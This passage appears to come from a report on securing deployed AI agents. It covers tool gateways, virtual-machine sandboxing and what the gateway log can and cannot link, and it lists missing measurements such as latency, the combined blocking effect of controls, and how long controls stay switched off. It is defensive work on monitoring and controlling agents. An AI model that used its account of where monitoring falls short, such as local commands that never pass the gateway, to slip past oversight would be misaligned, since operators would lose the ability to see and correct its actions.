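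The loss is modest for this agent because it has no shell and its important actions, which are database queries, emails and refunds, all pass through the tool gateway. The gateway's log can link an email to a ticket and a customer, which a list of system calls cannot do. A coding agent does much of its work through local commands that never reach a gateway, so its operator loses more by moving it to a virtual machine and has more reason to monitor inside the guest.

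### Measurements that are still missing

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 framework for Kubernetes reports no measurements of its own but lists those still needed: the delay that the gateway and policy engine add to each tool call, the time to obtain a sandbox, the slowdown under gVisor and Kata, and the number of approvals per incident and how long each takes. Without these, an operator can't tell which of the seven layers would cause the most trouble.

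It is also unclear how many tasks the controls would block together. Nasr and colleagues tested each detector separately, and the tasks each one blocked can't simply be added to those blocked by information-flow labels or a strict gateway, because several controls may block the same task. To measure the combined effect, someone would have to run all the controls on the same tasks, then remove one control at a time.

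Anthropic's behavioural data cover permission prompts in one coding agent. They don't show whether companies keep an egress allowlist short after the first month, or what staff do when a DLP scanner repeatedly blocks legitimate emails. The shop could track this itself by counting the exceptions it adds and removes, the alerts staff dismiss without opening, and the hours each control is switched off.
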